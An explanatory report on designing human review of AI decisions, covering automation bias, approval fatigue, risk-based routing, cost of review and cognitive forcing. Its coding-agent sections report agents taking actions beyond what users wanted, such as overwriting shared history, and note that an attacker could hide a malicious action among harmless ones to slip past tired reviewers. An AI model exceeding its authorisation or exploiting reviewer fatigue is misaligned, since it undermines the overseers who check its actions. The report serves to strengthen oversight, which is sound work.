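# Designing review workflows that prompt human reviewers to challenge AI decisions

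## What human review of AI decisions is for, and why reviewers defer

In human review of AI decisions, an AI system decides or recommends something and a person, the reviewer, must accept, change, reject or escalate the result. Radiologists check an AI's reading of a scan, case handlers check its verdict on a benefit application, and programmers approve commands before a coding agent runs them. Organisations want reviewers to catch the AI's mistakes, ideally before they affect a patient or an applicant. They also want a person who can answer for the decision and hear an appeal, and in some fields the law requires one. All of this depends on the reviewer sometimes disagreeing with the AI. In practice, reviewers often approve wrong outputs, and a signature on every file doesn't show how often that happens.

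### The claims office

Suppose a claims office uses an AI system to decide 10,000 claims a month, and a person signs off each decision. The AI gets 400 claims wrong, so its error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong before review, is 4%. The reviewers do not know which 400 are wrong. They can accept a decision or challenge it. A challenge is any act that questions the decision, such as asking for evidence, escalating, changing it or rejecting it. An override is a challenge that replaces the AI's decision with a different one. The table shows the four possible outcomes, using invented figures for the reviewers' choices.

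| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer challenges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 9,120 | 480 | 9,600 |
| AI is wrong | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 9,420 | 580 | 10,000 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers challenge, here 100 of 400, or 25%. The false challenge rate is the share of correct outputs that they challenge, here 480 of 9,600, or 5%. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, which happened 300 times. Underreliance means rejecting a correct output, which happened at most 480 times and probably fewer, since some reviewers will have asked for a document, read it and then accepted the output.

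The challenge rate, the share of all outputs that reviewers challenge, is 5.8%. It is the easiest of these figures to collect because nobody has to know which decisions were wrong, but it is a poor guide to the others. Reviewers who picked 580 claims at random would have the same challenge rate but would catch about 23 errors instead of 100.

More challenges can also lead to more mistakes overall. Let c be the catch rate and w the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly override, and assume that reviewers correct every error they catch. The number of wrong decisions after review is then 400 × (1 − c) + 9,600 × w. Review lowers the total only if c is more than 24 times w, because there are 24 correct decisions for every wrong one. At a catch rate of 25%, reviewers correct 100 errors a month. If they wrongly override more than 100 of the 480 correct decisions they challenge, the office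 would have made fewer mistakes by letting the AI decide alone. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but a real office would not, because refusing a valid sickness claim may do far more harm than paying a doubtful one. Weighting mistakes by harm would move the break-even point, but wrong overrides would still offset some of the benefit of catching errors.

### Why reviewers defer

Some deference is reasonable. A reviewer who would decide 90% of claims correctly when working alone, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with the AI on 1,320 claims over the month. The reviewer would be right on 360 of these and the AI on the other 960, or 73%, so a reviewer who knows nothing more about the claim does better to defer. But a reviewer who defers on all 1,320 catches none of the AI's errors. A disagreement is therefore a reason to look for evidence that would settle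 the claim, such as a missing invoice or a policy clause, and only that evidence can justify an override.

Reviewers often show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. Researchers first described it in aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a 1992 experiment in which pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire and an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots did so, even though the cockpit's other indicators contradicted the advice, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Psychologists call acting on a wrong cue a commission error. A claims reviewer makes one by signing an AI's refusal when the file contains proof of entitlement. An omission error is a failure to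 act because the system gave no cue, as when a reviewer passes an obviously forged receipt because the AI did not flag it.

Researchers disagree about why people defer to automated advice. Some think people accept it to save the effort of checking, while others think they trust the system more than its record warrants. Jovchevski and colleagues report evidence that may reconcile the two explanations. When all the relevant data were easy to reach, people's belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether they would follow advice that the data contradicted. When the information was harder to get, attention and effort mattered more than belief. A designer might expect the same in a claims office, with misplaced trust the more likely cause of deference when the contradicting document is on the same screen, and effort the more likely cause when finding it takes ten minutes.

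Complacency means checking a system less carefully because it has long worked well. It overlaps so much with automation bias that *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses the two terms interchangeably. The review reports that the more accurate a system is, the more its users trust it and the less critically they read its output. Users also place more undue trust in output that is harder to verify. Both problems arise in the claims office. If errors fall at random, a reviewer who handles 50 claims a day will meet about two errors on an average day and none on roughly one day in eight, with no way to tell which days those are. Reviewers also lose practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) returns to what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, that the more the machine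 does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. The paper adds approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person works through request after request, which users of coding agents already report.

Reviewers can also trust an AI too little. People who have watched an algorithm make a mistake sometimes avoid it afterwards even though it outperforms them, a pattern called algorithm aversion. After a public scandal over a wrongly refused claim, reviewers in a claims office may override good decisions for months.

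Reviewers also defer because of anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience helped, but more than half of their ratings were still wrong when the suggestion was. The experimenters made up the suggestions, and wrong ones were far more common than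 a hospital would tolerate, so the percentages do not carry over to a clinic. The design also does not separate the effect of the ten correct suggestions from that of seeing an answer first.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Two reviewers who sign the same wrong refusal may have made different mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when a person follows the system without consulting readily available contrary evidence, and strong automation bias when the person has seen that evidence and follows the system anyway. In the claims office, the first reviewer never opened the doctor's letter. The second read it, saw that it supported the claim, and concluded that the AI must have information the letter did not mention.

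Jovchevski and colleagues treat the weak form as a kind of negligence and the strong form as deference to an authority. In their example from the 2003 Iraq war, which comes close to the strong form, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system acted on its threat classifications even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong, and three aircrew on friendly aircraft died. Review steps need different remedies for the two forms. A screen that makes reviewers open the letter may help the first reviewer but not the second, who needs grounds for believing that a person's reading can outweigh the AI's, and perhaps some assurance that disagreeing with the AI is part of the job.

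Both forms apply only when the reviewer could have checked. Jovchevski and colleagues rightly exclude cases in which an unreasonable workload made checking impossible. If the claims office allows 20 seconds a claim, the review step cannot work because its managers have left no time to check, and the reviewers have no bias that training could correct.

### What happens when professionals get wrong advice

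*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial that tested whether physicians who had learned about the weaknesses of language models would still follow a model's wrong recommendations. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference sources. The recommendations were free of errors for half of the physicians, while for the other half the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

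Three physicians scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group they were marking. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports averages over all six cases, although the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about twice as large.

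The trial had no group without access to the model's recommendations, so the gap combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of the good advice that the other group received. Some of the physicians given flawed advice might have missed the diagnosis unaided. The trial also had no untrained group, so although the 20 hours of training were certainly not enough, it cannot show whether they helped a little or not at all.

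Another experiment with doctors comes closer to separating overreliance from underreliance, because it compared their unaided answers with their answers after advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When a physician had been wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the correct advice 64.3% of the time. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time and otherwise switched to an incorrect one. The 64.6% figure is uncertain (the interval runs from 51.0% to 78.4%) because there were fewer such cases. It may also overstate how often reviewers would resist wrong advice in an ordinary review queue, where many have not formed their own answer.

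### Together or alone

The physicians did better with the model than without it. For an organisation deciding whether a review step improves accuracy, the more important comparison is between physicians using the model and the model alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, to make experiments with different scales comparable.

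People and AI together did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). An office that replaces an all-human process with AI plus review may therefore see its accuracy rise and credit the reviewers, when the AI alone would have done even better.

The average combines two opposite effects. People and AI together did better than either alone where people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (g = −0.54). One of the studies shows both effects with the same design and an AI that scored 73% on each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the pair 69%, while in classifying birds, people scored 81% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.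 If so, the claims office is in the unfavourable position of having an AI that outperforms its reviewers, at 96% to perhaps 90%, and better AI systems will put more workplaces in that position.

This does not settle whether review works, because the results varied enormously between experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after input from the AI, and very few experiments divided the work between the two in advance. Participants also had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. Only ten papers included such feedback. Their results tended to be better, by 0.34 on the same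 scale, though the interval just includes zero and no study had varied feedback experimentally. The finding is tentative, but claims offices rarely give reviewers this kind of feedback. A reviewer who wrongly approves a refusal may never hear of it, particularly if the applicant does not appeal.

### What the law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, meaning those in listed uses or products that can seriously affect people's safety or rights. Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 14* text, as consolidated in July 2026, a provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias, can disregard, override or reverse the output, and can stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to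 people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not yet apply. The EU postponed them in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Whether they will cover the claims office depends on what it pays out. In the European Commission's *Essential Services* examples, an AI that recommends to a case handler whether someone should receive unemployment benefit is high-risk. An AI that checks claims under a private health insurance policy falls outside the insurance category, which covers risk assessment and pricing.

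Requiring awareness of automation bias is a modest measure, given that 20 hours of training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Article 26 does cover deployers, but reviewers with formal authority to override the AI can still have so many cases that they have no time to use it.

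The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement". When an organisation makes a significant decision about a person in this way, it must tell them about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A reviewer's signature alone is therefore not enough to exempt a decision from these rules, and an organisation that relies on human review for the exemption needs some evidence that its reviewers do more than sign. The Act allows ministers to specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, but it sets no minimum time per case or share of errors that reviewers must catch.

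## Choosing which decisions reach a reviewer, and how many

An organisation may send every output to a reviewer so that its human involvement counts as meaningful. The claims office does this, but its long queue and rare errors reduce the share of errors that reviewers catch, even before screen or checklist design has any effect. Approval fatigue explains part of the drop. People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it rarely appears.

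### One dangerous command among many prompts

Some of the best measurements of approval fatigue come from coding agents, because they ask for approval so often. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a study environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and a research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so no dangerous command ran.

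The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, a model that allows or blocks each action the agent proposes, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it had allowed. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

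Anthropic commissioned this study of its own product and published it when making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects or risking their own files, which may have made them more careless than developers at work. Anthropic does not report how often they rejected harmless commands. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect who was still being tested, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. But even early in a session, the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands, so shorter sessions alone would not have fixed the problem.

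Many users have stopped reading the prompts or switched them off. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let commands run without a prompt, and almost all of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, traces 105 partly to problems with the user's review. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

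People who review one kind of work carefully may not review another kind carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. Heavy use of agents might explain both their awareness of incidents and their less careful approvals, but the result does not support the idea that warning people about the danger will make them read approval prompts.

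### Reviewing plans instead of single steps

Claude Code also shows users a plan before it starts some tasks, and they reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. These challenge rates don't show whether users review plans better, because the share of plans or prompts that deserved rejection is unknown. If one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. A user may also reject a sound plan because it made them realise they wanted something else. Nobody has yet put a dangerous step into a plan and counted how many users noticed.

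The contrast does show that the same people who approve single commands with little scrutiny are willing to object when asked about what they want done. Reviewers also see a plan only once per task, before the agent has started work. There is some evidence that they could find errors at that point. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model trace the origin of the error in 95 failed agent runs. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 56 runs the error lay in a plan or policy, so restoring the agent to an earlier state would only have repeated it.

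Many errors, however, arise after the plan. Of the errors in the same 95 runs, 34 began while an agent was carrying out an action, more than in any other phase. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would go on to do. But a developer who approves a plan to tidy up a code repository can't tell from it whether the agent will delete a colleague's branch. Plan review can therefore replace many routine approvals, but a reviewer still needs to check irreversible steps when they come up.

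### Why rare errors go unnoticed

Even people who are rested and have plenty of time miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and know it mainly from visual search, such as looking for a weapon in X-rayed luggage. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer in laboratory studies has raised the share missed from 10% to 30% or 40%.

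Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect on professionals at work. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the ordinary screening queue of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. Even then, only about 1% of the cases in the queue were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found in the laboratory by at least one of the six, so all 15 were detectable. Prevalence was not the only difference between the settings, since the radiologists knew in the laboratory that they were in a study. But the absence of real patients there should, if anything, have made them less careful.

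Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to study how the rarity of targets affects people's judgements. Rarity had no clear effect on people's ability to tell a target from a non-target (g = 0.13, with an interval that includes zero), but it had a large effect on how much evidence they wanted before reporting one (g = −1.80, though small studies probably exaggerate the size). Professionals were no less affected than novices. If reviewers of claims behave the same way, training them to recognise errors will do little, because they can already recognise errors but have come to expect none.

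The same analysis complicates the case for giving reviewers feedback, which seemed to help in the experiments that Berger and colleagues re-examined. The prevalence effect was larger in studies where people found out after every case whether they had been right. When errors are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was wrong, so reviewers may learn not to expect errors. Similar learning may explain part of the decline among Anthropic's testers, who had seen 50 harmless prompts in a row. A break would relieve a tester's fatigue but would not change a learned expectation that the prompts are always harmless.

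A 4% error rate can hide much rarer kinds of error. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Their detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the claims office, most errors may be missing signatures, and a reviewer who has become good at spotting them may still miss a forged receipt that turns up once a month.

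Adding reviewers helps less if they all share the same bias. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an experiment that pooled several people's judgments of each image. Pooling reduced misses in almost all conditions, but in one of two studies it increased them when only 10% of images contained the target. For example, if each person misses 60% of the errors, independently of the others, a majority vote among three people misses 65%. An office that uses several reviewers for rare errors would do better to let a single challenge stop a decision, which would catch 78% of the errors in this example but also produce more false challenges.

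### What hospitals learned from drug alerts

Hospitals have struggled with this problem for decades. When a doctor orders two drugs that interact badly, the prescribing software shows an alert, and the doctor can change the order or dismiss the alert. (Hospitals call dismissing it an "override", the reverse of the word's meaning in this report.) *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites research in which clinicians dismissed 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of these dismissals were right because the alerts did not matter for the patient.

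In May 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own record system with a commercial one. The old system issued alerts from a short list of drug interactions that had been refined over two decades, while the new one used a much longer list. Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, compared the six months before the switch with the six months after. Alerts that interrupted the doctor rose about sixfold, from roughly 2 to 11 per 100 orders, and the share that doctors acted on fell from 30.7% to 6.2%.

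For the most severe interactions, acceptance fell from 100% to 8.4%. The old figure does not reflect doctors' judgment, because the old system did not let them order those combinations. Doctors could dismiss medium-severity alerts in both systems, so that comparison is fairer, and acceptance of those alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. An increase in trivial alerts cannot fully explain this drop, because acceptance also fell for the same pairs of drugs. For the antidepressant citalopram with the stomach medicine omeprazole, it fell from 29.6% to 8.9%.

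Nine months after the change, the hospital hid the least severe alerts unless a doctor asked for them, which halved the number of interruptions. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. Wright and colleagues conclude that fatigue contributed to the low acceptance but that other changes mattered more. The new system made severe and trivial warnings look nearly the same, showed them when the doctor was about to sign, after most of the work on the order was done, and let the doctor dismiss a whole batch with one click. Years earlier, when the old system began treating the severity tiers differently, acceptance of medium-severity alerts had risen from 10% to 29%. So shortening the queue may not be enough if the remaining items still look alike. Reviewers who have learned to ignore the queue may also need longer than the six months the hospital measured to start paying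 attention again.

### When a review pays for itself

A review costs time whether or not it finds anything. Let e be the error rate, c the catch rate, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and k the cost of one review, with L and k both in minutes of work. A review finds an error with probability e × c and then saves L, so on average it pays only if

e × c × L > k.

The break-even error rate is therefore k ÷ (c × L). The table shows how the break-even rate changes with the catch rate if a review takes 5 minutes and an uncaught error takes 600 minutes to fix.

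| Catch rate | Break-even error rate if an error costs 600 minutes | Break-even loss per error if 4% of outputs are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 417 minutes |
| 25% (claims office) | 3.3% | 500 minutes |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers, overall) | 6.1% | 919 minutes |
| 5% (the same testers after 50 prompts) | 16.7% | 2,500 minutes |

At the claims office, where the AI's error rate is 4% and reviewers catch 25% of errors, each 5-minute review saves an average of 6 minutes. Reviewing a month's 10,000 claims therefore takes 833 hours and saves 1,000. Each wrong override loses ten hours, so 17 a month would cancel the 167-hour gain. When the calculation left out reviewers' time, it took 100 a month to cancel the gain.

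The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, although reviewers who spend longer on a claim should find more errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a review as a search in which each extra minute finds fewer errors than the one before. If finding an error that is present takes κ minutes on average, a reviewer who looks for V minutes catches a share 1 − exp(−V/κ) of the errors. Lijo takes κ to be 5 minutes, the loss L to be 600 and the cost of repairing a caught error to be 10. With these values, checking is not worthwhile when the error rate is below κ ÷ (L − repair cost), or 0.85%.

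That threshold is much lower than 2.8%, mostly because Lijo's reviewer finds errors faster. Such a reviewer would catch 63% of them in 5 minutes, and a fixed 5-minute review would break even at 1.3%. The threshold is lower still because the reviewer can also choose a shorter check, and the first minute of a review catches the most errors. The claims reviewers catch only 25% in 5 minutes, which in this model means they take about 17 minutes on average to find an error. At a 4% error rate, their best review length is then 5.3 minutes, almost exactly what they spend now. More time per claim would gain the office very little, but making errors quicker to find in the file would help a lot.

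The model also predicts that reviewers who trust the AI too much lose more time than they save. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 once the extra errors are counted. Lijo tested the prediction by having one language model check financial briefs drafted by another. Looking up a figure took 3 minutes and an uncaught error counted as 600 minutes lost, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. The true rate was 30%. When the reviewing model was told it was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and let a wrong figure through in 9 of the 40. When told the true rate, it let none through. Human reviewers may not follow stated odds so literally, but the result is a reason not to advertise an accuracy figure that the office has not measured on its own cases.

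An office that wants to stop reviewing a type of claim has to show that the error rate for that type is below the break-even point. If n audited claims contain no errors, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. A break-even point of 2.8% therefore requires about 107 audits in a row with no errors, and a break-even point of 0.85% requires about 352. The audits have to be thorough enough to find any error.

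### Reviewing everything or a random sample

Reviewing everything leaves out no type of case, and it makes sense where errors are frequent or very serious and the queue is short. With a long queue, it can let more errors through than reviewing less. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When this reviewer checked all 125 actions by a coding agent, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions. The result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not evidence about people, though the reliability of Anthropic's testers declined in a similar way from a much lower starting point. Turan adds that an attacker could exploit the decline by hiding one malicious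 action among many harmless ones.

A random sample takes little time to review and is the only method here that gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, but it prevents few errors. If the claims office reviewed 5% of its claims at random, the 500 claims would contain about 20 errors. Its reviewers would catch five and report an error rate of 1% when the true rate is 4%. A sample meant to measure errors therefore needs a deeper check than the daily review. In the US food assistance programme SNAP, state auditors re-examine the files of randomly chosen households, interview the recipients again and collect new information. The government uses the results to estimate each state's payment error rate.

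### Routing by risk, stakes and uncertainty

Routing means using what is known about each case to decide whether a person reviews it. Good routing shortens the queue and raises the share of cases with errors, which counters both fatigue and the prevalence effect. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated two ways to route SNAP cases before payment. A statistical model can score how likely each case is to contain an error, but the score does not show where the error might be. A language model can flag a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that does not match the payslip. Using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with flags.

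The advantage depends on assumptions about a flagging system that nobody had yet shown to work on SNAP cases. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80% of flags would point to real errors and that a reviewer would correct 80% of those in 5 minutes each, while a general check of one part of a file took 10 minutes and succeeded half the time. On the break-even formula, such a flag is worth checking if correcting an error is worth more than 8 minutes of reviewer time. The ranking of the two methods held across a wide range of other assumptions. However, flags cannot reveal facts missing from the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. In the combined method, reviewers therefore check the flags first and then review unflagged cases in order of risk.

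Routing by stakes sends a person the decisions that would do the most harm if wrong. Microsoft has argued for escalating only high-impact or uncertain actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A claims office might review every refusal of sickness benefit but only a few small payments. Small errors can still add up if they all fall on the same people. Somebody also has to decide what counts as high stakes. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the simulated reviewers agreed only moderately on which of the 125 actions were dangerous.

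Reversibility is often easier to judge than stakes, but an action can look reversible when its effects are not. An office can correct an underpayment next month, but by then the applicant may have lost their flat because of it. Claude Code's automated check does not examine edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can inspect and undo them. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test using deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the system missed many more dangerous actions than Anthropic had reported, partly because it did not check these edits.

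Routing by the AI's uncertainty is easy if the system gives a usable confidence score. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 low-confidence questions that the researchers passed to people, so low confidence did help locate errors. But compared with having no help, seeing the AI's two best answers significantly raised people's accuracy only on questions the AI had got right, not on those it had got wrong.

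Errors the AI makes confidently are a more basic problem because they never reach a reviewer. Suppose the claims office reviews only the 1,000 claims on which its AI is least certain, and these contain 200 of the 400 errors. The AI is wrong on one in five of the claims in this queue, and a 5-minute review saves 30 minutes on average. The office does a tenth of the reviewing and catches 50 errors instead of 100, or the full 100 if the catch rate doubles because the queue is shorter and has a higher share of errors. The other 200 errors go through however good the reviewers are, and only a random audit of the confident decisions would show that they exist.

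A router that chooses which decisions reach a reviewer should not learn from past approvals alone, because it could stop asking about decisions that reviewers usually approved out of fatigue rather than a preference not to be asked. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when pressed for time.

Batching groups decisions so that a reviewer can handle the same number with fewer interruptions. Putting similar claims side by side may also make an odd one stand out. But the reviewer may approve the batch as a whole, much as doctors in Boston could dismiss several alerts with one click. Long batches also tire reviewers. Batches should therefore be short and require a separate decision on each case, at least where an error would be serious.

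### Automated checks, with people for the exceptions

An automated check can read every case without tiring, and people can deal with what it stops or cannot settle. In Claude Code, a classifier makes a fast first pass that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower second pass that rechecks whatever the first flagged. A blocked agent looks for a safer route, and the system hands over to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

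In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. Obviously dangerous commands, like those in the experiment with 1,053 testers, are an easier test, so the 89% catch rate should not be expected on ambiguous cases. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

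The automated check also did better in real use, though this evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Another model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may account for some of the gap.

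For the claims office, an automated check would be most useful for catching errors that a second reading of the file can reveal, such as a refusal that contradicts the doctor's letter. It may miss some of the same errors as the first AI, especially if both rely on the same model or the same incomplete file. Human reviewers would then mostly see the cases where the two systems disagree, along with the refusals that the office always reviews because of the harm they can do. The office would also need to audit a random sample of the claims that both systems passed, since an error that both missed would otherwise be found only if the applicant complained.

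## Having the reviewer judge before seeing the AI's answer

The claims office has to decide when to show a reviewer the AI's answer. If the answer is on the screen from the start, the reviewer reads the whole file with it in mind. Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes the reviewer think before accepting the answer, and its best-known form hides the answer until the reviewer has recorded a judgment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed the idea from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose. People in their experiment accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Later experiments have had less encouraging results, partly because people who judge correctly at first often change their minds when the AI disagrees.

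### Four forcing steps and what they cost

The reviewer opens the file without the AI's answer, decides whether to pay or refuse the claim, and records the decision. The AI's answer then appears, and the reviewer keeps or changes the decision. This step adds the most time, because a reviewer who used to check an answer now has to work one out. If that takes 20 minutes a claim instead of 5, the month's 10,000 claims take 2,500 more hours. Even one extra minute a claim would add 167 hours, which is all the time the office currently gains from review. Experienced staff may also resent repeating work the AI has already done, especially when the two answers nearly always match.

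With a wait, the reviewer sees the file immediately and the AI's answer after a fixed delay, which gives them time to form a view but doesn't require them to record it. A thirty-second delay on every claim loses 83 hours a month if reviewers sit idle, but much less if they read the file while they wait. The office cannot easily tell which they do. Staff who suspect the software is holding back a finished answer will probably find the delay irritating.

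An office can also hide the AI's answer until the reviewer presses a button. Buçinca and colleagues' reason for this design is that people sometimes resist advice they did not ask for when it contradicts them. The button costs almost nothing and annoys few people. But a reviewer can press it as soon as the file opens, and after a few hundred claims that may become a habit.

The last form shows the AI's answer from the start but blocks the "accept" button until the reviewer gives a reason, such as the document that supports the refusal. This comes too late to prevent anchoring, but it may still prompt a reviewer to open the doctor's letter when they otherwise wouldn't have. Typing takes time, and reviewers under pressure are likely to paste the same sentence into every file. Asking for reasons only when reviewers disagree is worse, because it makes accepting the AI's answer quicker than rejecting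 it.

### The founding experiment

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 199 people online and showed them pictures of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with a similar flavour and less carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

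Each participant worked through two blocks of questions, usually with a different screen in each. One of the six screens had no AI. Two showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The other three used forcing. On the first, participants decided before seeing the suggestion and could then update their answer. On the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and on the third, they clicked to see it. The table gives the share of questions on which participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

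| | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI's suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, participants followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it at once, compared with 48% with a forcing screen. Forcing reduced overreliance, but people with no AI still did far better on the same questions. The three forcing screens did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that recording a judgment first works better than a 30-second wait.

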